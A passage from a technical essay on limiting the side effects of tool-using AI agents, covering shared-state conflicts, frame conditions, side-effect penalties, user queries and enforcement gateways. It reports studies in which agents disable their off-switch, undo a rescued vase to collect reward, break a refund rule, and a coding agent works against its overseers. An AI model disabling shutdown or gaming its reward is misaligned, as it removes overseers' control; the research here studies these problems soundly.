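If there are fewer than 30, adding Ann gives at most 30, and otherwise nothing changes, so RI is true at the end either way. Outside this section of code the program owns no shared cells, so its precondition and postcondition are both emp, the assertion that the store is empty. The same is true of Carol's program. The parallel rule failed earlier because it required P ∗ P, but now it requires only emp ∗ emp, which is true of the empty store. The two programs can therefore run together without exceeding the limit.

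After Ann's program releases the lock, another program can take the lock and remove her. The postcondition therefore can't guarantee that she still has a place, and her program can only record that it gave her one.

(Brookes and O'Hearn's proof that the logic is sound requires each invariant to be precise, which means that it picks out a definite part of the store. The one above does, because it covers exactly the students' cells. A later proof, in *Precision and the Conjunction Rule in Concurrent Separation Logic* (2011), also allows imprecise invariants if one gives up a rule for combining postconditions.)

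Ownership can also pass from the resource to a program. In Brookes and O'Hearn's example, one program puts a memory cell into a buffer and another takes it out, after which only the second may use it. A registration system could treat places the same way. Ann's agent would take the last place out of a pool, as an airline holds a seat, and could then spend several minutes asking Ann about her timetable. Carol's agent would find the pool empty. An agent would need the lock only while taking a place.

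O'Hearn justified the logic with the principle that a piece of code "can access only those portions of state that it owns." This is guaranteed only for programs that people have proved with the logic. A staff member who edits the database directly doesn't take the lock, so they can add a 31st student while Ann's program is counting.

### Refusing a write after a change

The version check relies on the shared system instead. Each record has a version number that increases with every change. A write must include the version number that the agent read, and the system rejects the write if that number is out of date.

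It matters a great deal which record has the number. If Ann's and Carol's enrolment records each have their own, the check doesn't prevent the error, because nobody else touched Carol's record between steps 2 and 4. The system would accept her enrolment as the 31st. The check has to cover what the agent relied on, which was the count. Suppose instead that CS100 as a whole has a version number, that it is 57 when both agents count, and that every enrolment raises it:

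1. Ann's agent sends its write with version 57. The system accepts it and moves to version 58.
2. Carol's agent sends its write with version 57, and the system refuses it.
3. Carol's agent reads the course again, finds 30 records and reports that the course is full.

The system must check the number and make the change as one indivisible step, or another write could happen between the two. *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (2026) describes such a check for agents that write code together. Its software, STORM, records the version of every file an agent has read, including files it does not intend to change. If any of those versions is out of date, STORM rejects the write and returns the current state.

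A list needs its own version, separate from the versions of the items on it. In the Kubernetes case, geo was still running the faulty software version when the second agent copied it, so checking whether geo had changed would not have prevented the copy. The repair agent's list of services was out of date by the time it made its repairs. Checking only the three services it was repairing would not have revealed this, but checking the list would have stopped the repairs.

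A version check requires only that all writes by other parties raise the version number. Those parties don't have to disclose their code, promise anything or know that Ann's agent exists. This makes it the most practical of the four repairs for a system with unknown users, though it can't cover reads that the software doesn't detect. Lyu and colleagues report that S-Bus, a system that uses agents' web requests to reconstruct what they have read, missed 74% of reads in one set of coding tasks. The check also doesn't protect Ann's place after her agent has finished.

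### Measurements with language-model agents

Security researchers call the gap between steps 2 and 4 a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. The problem predates language models, but they make the gap longer. Yang and colleagues point out that a tool call usually takes milliseconds, while the model's reasoning beforehand may take seconds or minutes.

In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) examined 66 tasks involving banking, travel, Slack messages and office work. They judged by hand that in 56 of the tasks, a later tool call assumed that something read earlier was still true. They counted these possible problems but did not change the data during the runs, so the result shows that opportunities for failure are common in ordinary tasks, not that agents often fail.

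They also tried three defences with OpenAI's GPT-4o, now an old model. Rewriting the user's request to discourage such plans only reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53. An automatic detector found only 14% of the problems in the agent's own plans. Joining two tool calls into one shortened the average gap from 1.70 seconds to 0.07, but another program can still write in that time unless the system locks the data. With all three defences, the share of runs containing a vulnerable sequence fell from 12% to 8%.

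Websites pose the same problem because a page can change after an agent plans a click but before it clicks. The survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) cites a study that found exploitable gaps between planning and acting in ten open-source browser agents.

*S-Bus* (2026) deliberately created conflicts by having four agents write to one shared entry under a rule that the last write wins. Agents silently overwrote each other's work in all 20 trials, which is unsurprising because nothing in the set-up could stop them.

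In the most informative experiment, Lyu and colleagues took ten tasks from two existing benchmarks, one for office work and one for repairing live services, and gave each task a second agent whose work would conflict with the first agent's. They ran each pair ten times under each method, using DeepSeek's v4 flash model. A run passed if the final state was one the agents could have produced by working one after the other.

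| Method | Result | Speed compared with running one agent at a time | Tokens compared with running one agent at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coordination | 13% of runs passed | About 1.5 times | About the same |
| Locks held until the agent finishes | 0.81 deadlocks per run | 1.04 times | Substantially more |
| Version check at the end | 0.95 restarts per run | 0.93 times | 1.83 times |
| Notifying the agent of changes | Pass rate about 5% below one-at-a-time runs | 1.4 times | 1.15 times |

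The 13% shows that agents seldom notice such conflicts unaided. Lyu and colleagues designed every pair to conflict, so the figure doesn't estimate how often agents fail in practice. Locks and version checks made the results much more reliable but used up nearly all the time saved by running the agents together. Agents read widely before they act, so they either lock a lot of state or rely on a lot of information that can go out of date. Locks can lead to deadlock, where each agent waits for a lock that the other holds. With the version check, an agent whose reads had gone out of date discarded all its work and started again.

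These problems come from checking a whole task at once. A booking tool that counts the records and adds Ann in one step would hold its lock only briefly, whatever the model did before or after.

Lyu and colleagues' own method is notification. Their software puts the agents in a fixed order before they start. When one agent changes something that a later agent in the order has read, the software notifies the later agent. That agent decides whether the change matters and corrects only the affected steps. The software also undoes writes that arrived in the wrong order. In the Kubernetes case, the second agent updated its copy after being notified that geo had changed. In CS100, Carol's agent would be notified that Ann had taken the last place. The method depends on the model's judgment, and in 5 of 100 runs the agent received the notice but misjudged whether the change mattered.

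Agents can also work on separate copies of some kinds of state, such as code. Yang and colleagues quote results from CAID, a system for coding agents, which scored 63.3% when each agent had its own copy of the files and 55.5% when they didn't. A single agent scored 57.2%, so adding agents without separate copies made the results slightly worse. Copies don't suit a registration system, because two copies of CS100 would each show the same free place.

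Some evidence also suggests that a better interface helps agents regardless of the model. *Callability Is Not Operability* tested three models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, on tasks where a record or a permission changed before the agent acted. Interfaces with stronger safeguards, such as writes that succeed only if the record's version is unchanged, reduced unsafe changes by 50 percentage points across 72 matched pairs of runs. The experimenter again introduced every record or permission change deliberately, so the figure measures how well the safeguards work when such changes occur, but not how often agents would need them.

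### Who removed Bob?

Suppose Ann's agent finishes in the evening, and the next morning someone compares CS100 with its state before the agent started. Ann and Carol now have records, and Bob's is gone. If only the agent could change the system, the comparison would prove that it had enrolled Carol and removed Bob, which are both changes outside its write set.

That inference depends on the closed-system assumption, which is false here. Bob may have left the course himself, the nightly program may have removed him for unpaid fees, or the agent may have deleted his record. All three lead to the same final state, so comparing states can't show which one happened.

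This is more than a question of blame, because the right response depends on the answer. If the agent deleted Bob's record by mistake, someone should restore it. If Bob left by choice, restoring it would enrol him against his wishes. *Callability Is Not Operability* gives a general definition of such cases. Let Γ(h) be what an agent can observe after history h. The agent's position is ambiguous if

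Γ(h) = Γ(h′),

but no action is safe after both h and h′. A more capable model may guess better which history occurred, but it can't guarantee the right action, because the information isn't there.

The missing information is a record of who made each change. The agent's own trace contains part of this record, so a score based on the trace wouldn't count Carol's enrolment against Ann's agent. The system's log can provide the rest if each agent has its own account. If Ann's agent uses Ann's password, the log will attribute its changes to Ann. The log must also cover every route into the system. Lyu and colleagues' method has the same requirement, since their proof assumes that every action on the shared state goes through a registered tool, and no one would be notified of a direct edit to the database.

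Even a complete log of writes doesn't fully explain how the course ended up with a 31st student. It shows that Carol's agent wrote last, when the course was already full, but not that the agent had counted 29 records a moment earlier, so the agent looks as if it ignored the limit. To distinguish an outdated count from deliberate overbooking, the log would also have to record what each agent read and when. It would then show that both agents followed the same procedure, and that Ann's agent would have exceeded the limit if Carol's had written first.

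## How can limits be set when the state cannot be listed?

A frame condition protects every state variable outside the write set, so someone must first decide what the state variables are. The designers of a registration system have done this for their database, but nobody has done it for an office or a home, where an agent may change things that no one thought to describe. Some researchers have written limits in general terms or had the agent ask about whatever the user left out. Others have penalized the agent for changing too much, but all of these approaches require deciding what counts as a change.

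### Fodor's refrigerator

The philosopher Jerry Fodor doubted that most things stay the same when somebody acts. Some actions, such as detonating a bomb, change a great deal. His deeper objection, published in 1987 and explained in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that how much an action changes depends on which properties one counts. He defined a particle as a "fridgeon" at a given time if and only if his refrigerator is on at that time. Switching on the refrigerator therefore changes a property of every particle in the universe.

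The logician Murray Shanahan replied that a program can describe this effect concisely. One definition covers all the particles:

fridgeon(x, s) ≡ particle(x) ∧ on(refrigerator, s).

The program needs only one axiom about change, the one for the switch. Fridgeons therefore do not affect the technical frame problem, which is about writing such descriptions briefly. But they undermine the claim that few things change, and with it any rule that requires an agent to change few things.

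The encyclopedia compares the argument with a puzzle by Nelson Goodman. Before some future time t, only green things are "grue", and after t, only blue things are. Every green emerald examined before t is also grue, so the same observations seem to support the prediction that emeralds will be blue after t. Predicting from past cases and presuming that most things persist both work only if we choose the right properties, and logic doesn't tell us which those are.

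Ordinary software has variables that behave a little like fridgeons. Suppose the first of 40 people leaves a waiting list. If the state variables are people's positions, all 40 change, because the other 39 move up, but if they are records of who is on the list, only one changes. An agent told to change as few positions as possible would remove the last person rather than the first, while an agent told to change as few records as possible would have no preference. Neither count measures how much a place on the list matters to the person who loses it.

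The frame condition has the same weakness. Enrolling Ann changes whether CS100 has an even number of records, so if v ranges over everything one could define, no agent can enrol her and keep v′ = v for every v outside W. The condition has to cover only a chosen list of variables, such as the fields the database stores, and leave out whatever the system computes from them. This works, but programmers choose which fields to store for reasons such as speed, which have little to do with what people want protected.

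### Statements that the agent must preserve

*The First Law of Robotics* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994) begins with two agents that do as they are told. One fills a pothole but leaves a steamroller and an oil slick on the highway. The other, told to bring disk use below 90%, deletes irreplaceable files that have no backup.

Their remedy is to let people write general statements for the agent to preserve. Let C be such a statement, and let Cθ be C with its variables replaced by particular names. Let a plan take the world through the states s₀, s₁, …, sₙ.

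- dont-disturb(C): if Cθ is true in s₀, it must be true in every state from s₁ to sₙ.
- restore(C): if Cθ is true in s₀, it must be true in sₙ, unless the goal requires it to be false.

The variables let one statement cover things its writer has never heard of. For example, dont-disturb(enrolled(x, c)) protects every existing enrolment in every course, including Bob's. The agent can still enrol Ann because she was not enrolled at the start. Adding dont-disturb(¬enrolled(x, c)) as well would prevent the agent from adding or removing any enrolment.

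A dont-disturb condition takes priority over the user's goal, and the goal takes priority over a restore condition. So an agent should refuse to free disk space if the only way is to delete protected files, but it should go ahead with a task even if it has to leave one file uncompressed.

The planner checks each new action before adding it to the plan. Suppose the condition is that every file must either exist or have a copy on tape, and the planner is considering deleting a file called paper.tex that has no copy. It has four possible repairs:

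1. Disavow the problem, if the file was already missing at the start. Here it wasn't.
2. Confront it, if the action deletes the file only under some condition that the planner can make false. This deletion is unconditional.
3. Evade it, by making the other half of the statement true. The planner can copy the file to tape first.
4. Refuse the action and look for another way to free space.

The check takes little computation, since the amount grows only with the number of effects and the length of the condition. But if CS100 were full, the planner would not drop Bob and might instead raise the course limit, unless somebody had also written a condition about limits. General statements cover many more cases than a list of forbidden acts, but they still protect only the kinds of thing their writer had in mind.

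A restore condition is also risky when state is shared, because Carol could take Bob's place before the agent puts him back. Weld and Etzioni assumed that the agent knows the whole initial state and is the only cause of change. They considered having the agent tidy up after other people too, but realized that it might start while someone was still working. They also guessed that users would find an agent that guards them against their own mistakes "extremely annoying".

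### Permitted changes and questions to the user

Alexander Turner proposed in 2018 that designers instead write a whitelist of permitted transitions, which are changes from one particular value or kind of thing to another. A list containing only "not enrolled to enrolled" would let an agent add students but not remove them, a distinction that a write set can't express. However, an agent penalized for every unlisted transition has a reason to stop other people from causing one, for instance by preventing Bob from leaving a course. Counting only the transitions that the agent itself causes could avoid this, but it requires some way of telling what would have happened without the agent.

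A whitelist can also be too short, since few users have the patience to list everything they would accept. In the same year, Zhang, Durfee and Singh, in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, let the agent ask. They divide the state variables, which they call features, into three sets:

- free: the agent knows that it may change them.
- locked: the agent knows that it must not.
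- unknown: nobody has told the agent either way.

The agent treats unknown variables as locked until the user says otherwise. The free set is therefore a write set, and each variable the user approves is added to it.

Asking about every unknown variable would be tedious, so the agent first works out which answers could affect its plan. In the paper's example, a robot has to turn off a switch in another room. The shortest route dirties a carpet. Three longer routes go through a closed door, and two of those also require moving a box. The house also has a third box and another door, but the robot would leave them alone whatever the user answered, so it never asks about them. The algorithm finds this out by computing the best route with different sets of variables locked. It can skip 11 of the 16 combinations of the four variables that matter.

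If the agent may interrupt the user only once, it picks the question with the smallest worst-case regret. Suppose the user has ruled out the carpet and allowed the robot to open the door, and the remaining route takes 20 steps. Moving box 1 would shorten the route to 12 steps and moving box 2 would shorten it to 14, but the robot may ask about only one box.

- If it asks about box 1, the worst case is a "no" when the user would have allowed box 2. The robot takes 20 steps instead of 14, a regret of 6.
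- If it asks about box 2, the worst case is a "no" when the user would have allowed box 1. The robot takes 20 steps instead of 12, a regret of 8.

It therefore asks about box 1. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, a later paper by the same researchers, Zhang, Durfee and Singh, covers agents that start with no safe plan. The goal is to find one with as few questions as possible, or to prove that none exists.

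All this helps only with variables the agent knows about. Zhang and colleagues assume a complete model of the environment, so their robot knows that walking on the carpet dirties it. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects* (2022) considers agents that are unaware of their side effects. One of them dirties a rug by pushing a box over it, and would never ask about the rug because it doesn't know there is anything to ask. The paper suggests that such agents learn from users' feedback, or that users alter the surroundings to make the damage less likely.

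### Effects on what others can do

In 2022, Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, tried to measure what a change means for other people. They distinguish:

- fluent side effects, which are any unrequested changes in state variables;
- goal side effects, where another agent could have reached some goal before the plan but can't afterwards;
- policy side effects, where another agent's particular way of reaching a goal no longer works, even if some other way does.

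In the main example, a robot truck drives to a factory and leaves oil on every square it touches. A beaver and a raccoon can't enter oily squares, but the truck can clean up to three of those squares. An ordinary plan changed 17 variables unnecessarily and blocked all three of the animals' goals. The plan with the fewest unnecessary changes made 13 and still blocked all three goals. When the planner minimised the number of blocked goals instead, its plan blocked only one.

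Counting changes does even worse in another of the 12 test problems. The plan with the fewest side effects changed two variables where the ordinary plan changed six, but it blocked a goal that the ordinary plan left possible. Fodor's worry is therefore a practical one, because even with a fixed and sensible list of variables, a plan that changes fewer of them can do more harm.

Minimising blocked goals took between 14 and 97 seconds per problem, not counting setup time, compared with about half a second for ordinary planning. Someone must also list the goals that others might have, although the planner can weight each goal by how likely it is. The method also assumes that other agents act only after the plan has finished, which is seldom true of a registration system.

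This kind of planner picks the least harmful plan that reaches the goal, however harmful that plan is. If CS100 is full and the only way to get Ann a place is to drop Bob, the planner will drop him. A dont-disturb condition would rule that plan out.

Klassen, McIlraith and Muise (2022) suggest in *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* that planning models learned from data could represent details that no user thought of, so a planner could detect side effects that the user had missed. They also warn that such models may lead people to leave more out of their goals.

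### Penalties for lost options

In reinforcement learning, an agent receives a numerical reward after each action and learns to collect as much as it can. Designers can discourage side effects by subtracting a penalty. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, use the total

r − β · d(s; b),

where r is the reward for the task, s is the state that the agent has reached, b is a baseline state for comparison, d measures how far s departs from b, and β sets the weight of the penalty. They prefer a price to a ban because some tasks require irreversible changes. Nobody can make an omelette without breaking eggs, but a robot can walk around a vase.

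Their measure, relative reachability, counts the states that the agent can no longer reach. Let R(x; y) be the reachability of state y from state x:

R(x; y) = max over policies of E[γᴺ],

where N is the number of steps the agent takes to get from x to y, E is the average over chance events, and γ is a discount that makes distant states count for less. With γ = 1, R is simply the highest probability of ever reaching y. If S is the set of all states, the penalty is

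d(s; b) = (1/|S|) · Σ max(R(b; y) − R(s; y), 0), summed over every state y in S.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced states with goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of auxiliary reward functions besides the task's own. Qᵢ(s, a) is the most discounted reward that the agent could collect under the i-th function if it took action a now and pursued that reward from then on. Let ∅ stand for doing nothing. Then

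penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|,

scale(s) = Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅),

and the agent maximises

r(s, a) − λ · penalty(s, a) / scale(s).

The idea is that an action with a large effect on many arbitrary goals probably also affects the goal that the designers should have given the agent but didn't.

### A vase in a small grid

A grid with six squares is enough to compute both penalties by hand. R is the robot, V is a vase that breaks if the robot enters its square, and G is the goal:

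```
R V G
. . .
```

The robot loses one point for every step. The shortcut through the vase takes two steps and the way around takes four, so a robot with no other penalty breaks the vase.

For relative reachability, let γ = 1 and let the baseline be standing still. A state consists of the robot's position and the condition of the vase. The robot can be in five squares with the vase intact and in all six with it broken, which makes 11 states, all reachable from the start. After breaking the vase, the robot can reach only the six states in which it is broken, so the penalty is 5/11, or about 0.45. Going around the vase keeps all 11 states reachable, so it has no penalty. The detour scores two points less than the shortcut, so the robot prefers the detour if β × 5/11 is greater than 2, or β is above 4.4.

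For attainable utility preservation, take two auxiliary rewards and a discount of 0.9. One pays a point for each step at which the vase is intact. The other pays a point for each step at which the robot is in the bottom-left corner. A point at every step forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. The robot's first move then gives:

| | Stand still | Move right and break the vase | Move down |
|---|---|---|---|
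| Q for the intact vase | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Q for the corner | 8.1 | 7.29 | 9 |
| Penalty | 0 | 9.81 | 0.9 |
| Penalty divided by scale (18.1) | 0 | 0.54 | 0.05 |

Moving down incurs a penalty even though it brings the robot closer to the corner, because the penalty counts gains as well as losses. The scaled penalties total about 0.64 for the shortcut and 0.18 for the detour, so the robot takes the detour if λ is above about 4.3.

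### What to compare with

Only the robot moves in this grid. When other things move too, the choice of baseline can matter more than the choice between the two measures. Krakovna and colleagues tested this on three small grids, training a simple learning agent for 10,000 episodes and using 20 random seeds. They scaled the results so that 1 is the desired behaviour and 0 the unsafe behaviour.

The obvious baseline is the starting state. In one grid, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry person, and the robot can reach its own goal equally fast whether or not it takes the dish off the belt. The robot scored 0.8 with no penalty. It scored 0 when either relative reachability or attainable utility was used to penalize differences from the starting state, because it removed the sushi to stop the person from eating it. An agent in a registration system would similarly have a reason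 to stop Bob from dropping a course, since his leaving would make the system differ from its starting state.

Designers can avoid this by comparing the current state with the one that would exist if the agent had done nothing since the start. The sushi then disappears in both cases, and the robots scored close to 1 with every penalty. But this inaction baseline can make an agent undo its own work. In another grid, the robot earns its reward by taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. The vase would have broken if the robot had done nothing, so the robot is penalized for as long as the vase is whole. Robots with the discounted version of relative reachability took the vase off, collected the reward and put the vase back on the belt. They scored 0, while robots with no penalty scored 0.98. An agent that pays Ann's overdue fee to keep her in a course might likewise cancel the payment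 after getting its reward.

The stepwise inaction baseline compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. The robot is then penalized once for saving the vase and gains nothing by putting it back. Every penalty that used this baseline passed the vase test.

This baseline can miss delayed effects. When a robot puts a vase on a belt, the vase has not broken yet, and by the time it breaks, the baseline includes the broken vase. Turner and colleagues give an example with an off-switch and an auxiliary reward of one point for every step the agent is still running. With their discount of 0.996, disabling the switch now and running forever is worth 250 points, while doing nothing now and disabling it on the next step is worth 249. The penalty is therefore only 1, although the real choice is between running forever and shutting down. The remedy is to simulate several further steps of doing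 nothing after each option and compare the results.

They tested these choices in five grids, each with one behavior the agent must avoid: irreversibly pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its off-switch, putting a rescued vase back on a belt, or blocking a pallet on its way to a person. Each trial used 30 randomly generated auxiliary rewards.

| Method | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
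|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Failed | Failed | Failed | Passed | Passed |
| Relative reachability, inaction baseline | Passed | Passed | Failed | Failed | Passed |
| Attainable utility, starting-state baseline | Passed | Passed | Failed | Passed | Failed |
| Attainable utility, inaction baseline | Passed | Passed | Passed | Failed | Passed |
| Attainable utility, stepwise, no simulation | Passed | Passed | Failed | Passed | Passed |
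| Attainable utility, stepwise, losses only | Passed | Passed | Failed | Passed | Passed |
| Attainable utility, stepwise, with simulation | Passed | Passed | Passed | Passed | Passed |

Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass all five tests too if it used the same design choices, so the table is mostly evidence about baselines. The "losses only" row shows why their penalty counts gains. An agent that disables its off-switch keeps abilities it would have lost by doing nothing, and a penalty for losses alone doesn't count this. Krakovna and colleagues reply that counting gains can also discourage an agent from improving things.

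Doing nothing isn't always a sensible baseline. If an agent is driving on a winding road, doing nothing would crash the car and spill any coffee in it, so the agent isn't penalized for spilling coffee as it drives. Following the road would be a better baseline, but Krakovna and colleagues admit that such baselines are hard to define without knowing the task. When state is shared, the baseline also depends on what other people and programs would do. The agents that passed every test in the table had perfect models of small, predictable worlds, but a registration agent would have to predict whether Carol and the nightly program would have acted without it.

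Somebody also has to choose the penalty's weight. Krakovna and colleagues tried eight weights between 0.1 and 300 and kept the one that did best on a score hidden from the agent. A designer who could compute such a score for a real system would have little need for the penalty. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a weight so high that the agent does nothing useful and lowering it until the agent completes its task. This seems safer, but it still relies on somebody noticing when the weight is too low.

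### Whose abilities, and which ones

Penalties also depend on what the designer chooses to count. Suppose the designer leaves out the reward for an intact vase in the small grid and keeps only the one for the corner. The scaled penalties then total 0.40 for the detour and 0.20 for the shortcut, which favors breaking the vase. Relative reachability also fails to protect the vase if the state description leaves it out. There are then only six states, the robot can always reach all of them, and the shortcut incurs no extra penalty.

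The best reply comes from Turner and colleagues' experiments, which suggest that designers needn't guess which goals matter. The programs generated the auxiliary reward functions at random, and in the crate grid as few as five were enough. But each function assigned a number to every state, and the states already recorded where the crate was, so designers still need to choose the state variables. For larger worlds, Turner and colleagues propose using goals from an agent's earlier training, such as handling vases or cleaning. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to states that people care about, and learning these weights from human feedback.

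Both penalties measure only what the agent itself can still do. Klassen and colleagues point out that a tall robot can put something on a high shelf and still reach it, while shorter agents can't. In the gym case, the agent could remove the person in first place but couldn't put them back. Relative reachability would have penalised the removal if the agent had known this beforehand. If the agent had been able to restore the booking, the undiscounted version would have applied no penalty, even though the person might have missed a class in the meantime. Including other people's goals in the penalty would correct this, if somebody can say what those goals are.

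### Attempts with language models

Little of this work has been applied to agents built on language models. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) observes that researchers have mostly studied these agents' side effects during evaluation, for instance by having a second model imitate the tools. *Can You Undo It?* (2026), on classifying agents' actions by reversibility, cites relative reachability as earlier work. The penalties are hard to apply to these agents. Exact relative reachability compares every pair of states, and a system with 500 true-or-false variables has 2⁵⁰⁰ states, a number with 151 digits. Attainable utility preservation needs a Q-function for every auxiliary goal, which a language model doesn't provide.

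Asking the user questions seems easier to transfer, because a language model can already ask them. However, *Small agents should know what their tools do* found that none of the agents it trained learned to ask when a task left unclear which contact the user meant. The agents had not seen such tasks in training.

The closest adaptation of a penalty is by Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*. They keep the form of attainable utility preservation but replace the Q-functions with scores from "overseers", which can be smaller language models or simple rules. If U(s, a) is the main agent's own score for an action, qᵢ is the i-th overseer's score and a₀ is a cautious default such as doing nothing, the system picks the action that maximises

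U(s, a) − λ · Σᵢ |qᵢ(s, a) − qᵢ(s, a₀)|.

For example, suppose that CS100 is full. The agent can drop Bob to enrol Ann, which it scores at 1.0, or take the default action of reporting that the course is full, which it scores at 0.2. One overseer judges whether an action stays within the task and scores these two options 0.1 and 0.9. Another judges the effect on other students and scores them 0.2 and 0.9. The penalty for dropping Bob is 0.8 + 0.7 = 1.5, so the system reports that the course is full if λ is above about 0.53.

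The system also adjusts λ as it runs. After each action it observes a loss ℓ, which in the simplest case is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, and adds η(ℓ − α) to λ. Here α is the violation rate the designer will accept and η is the step size. If α is 0.05 and η is 0.1, a violation raises λ by 0.095 and a harmless action lowers it by 0.005, so 19 harmless actions cancel the effect of one violation. Overman and Bayati prove that the long-run violation rate stays at or below α if a large enough λ eliminates violations. In their tests, weaker overseers restrained a stronger coding agent that was deliberately working against them, and the method reduced ethical violations in text-based games. The violation rates closely matched the targets.

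These tests did not measure side effects on systems that other people use. The method also has a version of Fodor's problem, because the overseers' scores won't reflect a removal from the waiting list if none of them pays attention to the list. The guarantee concerns an average, so at α = 0.05 the agent may still cause a violation in one action out of 20. To adjust λ, someone or something has to detect each violation after it happens, and in the gym case Bird learned of the removal from the agent's message.

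## How can software keep a tool-using agent within its permitted changes?

A penalty makes an agent less likely to choose a harmful action, but it doesn't block an action the agent has chosen. An enforcement point, which is software that every action of the agent must pass through, can block it. The harness is a natural place for this software because the model never calls a tool directly, as Adam, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents*. A check there runs before the action changes anything.

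### The path of a tool call

Suppose the model proposes the call enrol(Ann, CS100). Software can check it at several stages:

| Stage | Information available | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Before the model writes | The task and the list of tools | Hide tools that the task doesn't need |
| While the model writes the call | The tool's name and the arguments so far | Reject an unknown tool or an argument of the wrong type |
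| When the call is complete | The whole call, earlier calls and anything the software can look up | Refuse a call for another student or a full course |
| Inside the tool | The operations that the tool performs | Block a write to the wrong file or a message to the wrong server |
| In the registration system | The current records | Check the caller's permissions and the course limit |

The registration system has the most accurate records, but the call doesn't show that the user wanted only one change to one student. The software next to the model has the user's request, but its information about the course may be out of date. That software is therefore the best place to enforce the task's limits, and the registration system is the best place to enforce the course's limits, such as 30 students.

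None of these checks helps if the agent has another route to the system. The imitation gym system had left such a route open. In *Agent Safety is a Box*, Brooker describes closing the other routes by running the agent in an environment whose network controls let it send data only to a gateway, which checks every call against a policy. Brooker is an engineer at Amazon Web Services, which sells a product of this kind.

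Brooker's sample policy lets a refund agent call the refund tool if the amount is below $500. Nothing the model reads can get a $500 refund past this check. But the policy examines each call separately, so 20 refunds of $499 would all pass. Brooker also mentions a better rule, under which a refund can't exceed the purchase price and each order can have only one. To apply it, the gateway would need the price and a record of earlier refunds, and it can't rely on the model to supply either.

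### Why an instruction is not enough

An instruction in the prompt does not enforce a limit on what the agent changes, because the harness carries out the model's call whether or not the call follows the instruction. The model receives the instruction as input along with the user's messages, emails and tool results.

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a simulated online shop. The system prompt required refunds to go to the original payment method or a gift card. A customer who had paid by credit card demanded a refund to a PayPal account, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to make it.

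Newer models may resist that customer, but Brooker has a more general objection to relying on instructions. People use agents because agents find ways around unforeseen obstacles, and it is hard to restrict what a model considers without losing this ability. An enforcement point leaves the model free to propose anything and restricts only what takes effect.

### Possible calls and permitted calls

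The simplest check is whether a call can work at all. In *StateMirror*, Shan, Huo and colleagues (2026) studied 4,398 runs of a coding agent and found that 9,595 of its 120,801 tool calls, about 8%, relied on a false assumption, such as that a file existed. Their software extracts these assumptions from a proposed call and checks them against the live environment before the call runs. In a test on 2,508 actions, 94% of its warnings were correct, and its overall score implies that it caught about 72% of the invalid calls. A typical check took 1.5 milliseconds, while a language model acting as judge took almost 18 seconds and was less accurate.

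If a lookup is inconclusive, the software lets the call through. This is reasonable when the aim is to save time, since an impossible call usually just fails, but it would be a bad rule for protecting Bob. Even a conclusive lookup wouldn't stop drop(Bob, CS100), because that call is possible. To refuse it, an enforcement point needs information about what the tool changes and what the task permits.

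### What does a tool change?

Tools usually come with a name, a description and a schema that lists the arguments and their types. *Contract2Tool* tests whether a language model can work out a tool's preconditions and effects from this material. The model writes a contract for each tool, and a program translates the contract into a fixed vocabulary of state variables and rejects invalid entries. The model can also use execution traces, which record the state before and after a call. Comparing the two states reveals effects that the documentation omits.

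The tests used 100 invented tools with known contracts. The F1 scores below penalize both missing and extra entries, and a perfect score is 1. The first three rows are averages over several models, and the last row is for the best model, Claude Opus 4.8.

| Evidence | Preconditions (F1) | Effects (F1) | Contracts exactly right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name only | 0.77 | 0.86 | 43% |
| Name, description and schema | 0.99 | 0.80 | 54% |
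| The same with documentation | 1.00 | 0.77 | 51% |
| Documentation and traces | 1.00 | 0.98 | 77% |

Documentation helped the models infer tools' preconditions but not their effects. For example, several models inferred that a calendar search produces a list of events, but the next tool needed the identifier of one event. The traces showed that the search supplied that identifier. Without traces, the models correctly rated a tool's risk as low, medium or high only about two-thirds of the time.

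The learned contracts were good enough for choosing tools. When a filter used them to show agents only the tool they needed next, agents completed 98% of 102 tasks, compared with 99% using the correct contracts and 78% when they saw all 100 tools. The filter also cut tokens per task by about 90%.

Limiting side effects is harder. A contract can only include effects from the fixed vocabulary, so if nobody included the outbox, the contract can't record that enrolling Ann sends a message, however many traces are collected. Traces also miss effects that occur only in rare conditions, and *Contract2Tool* used simulated tools, mostly in successful runs. The filter also selects tools rather than arguments, so an agent that can see the enrol tool can ask it to enrol Bob.

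Adam and colleagues take the effects from the tool's code instead. Their program uses static analysis, which examines code without running it and finds every operation that some run could perform. They tested it on a real server of programming tools, where one tool writes text to a file. They added code that also reports the tool's name and the length of the text to an outside server, and they left the description unchanged. The analysis produced this summary:

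- The path affects a file write.
- The content affects a file write.
- The content affects a network write.

The summary shows the undisclosed report, so a policy that forbids network access can block the tool. But the model supplies the file path only when it calls the tool, so the analysis can't predict where the tool will write. A user who wants to permit writes only in a workspace folder would have to block the tool or let it write anywhere.

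Adam and colleagues solve this with small sandboxes inside the tool, each a wrapper around a single operation. Each call includes the name of the permitted folder, and the wrapper blocks writes anywhere else. The tool's developer has to add the wrappers and may be careless, so a second analysis checks that every operation has one and that no code changes which folder is permitted before the call reaches the wrapper.

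One study compared four arrangements on three programming sessions. Each session had a version in which the agent did what the user intended and a version with an unwanted effect, such as publishing a secret key.

| Arrangement | Correct decisions out of 6 |
|---|---|
| No protection | 3 |
| One fixed sandbox around the whole server | 3 |
| Static analysis alone | 5 |
| Static analysis with small sandboxes | 6 |

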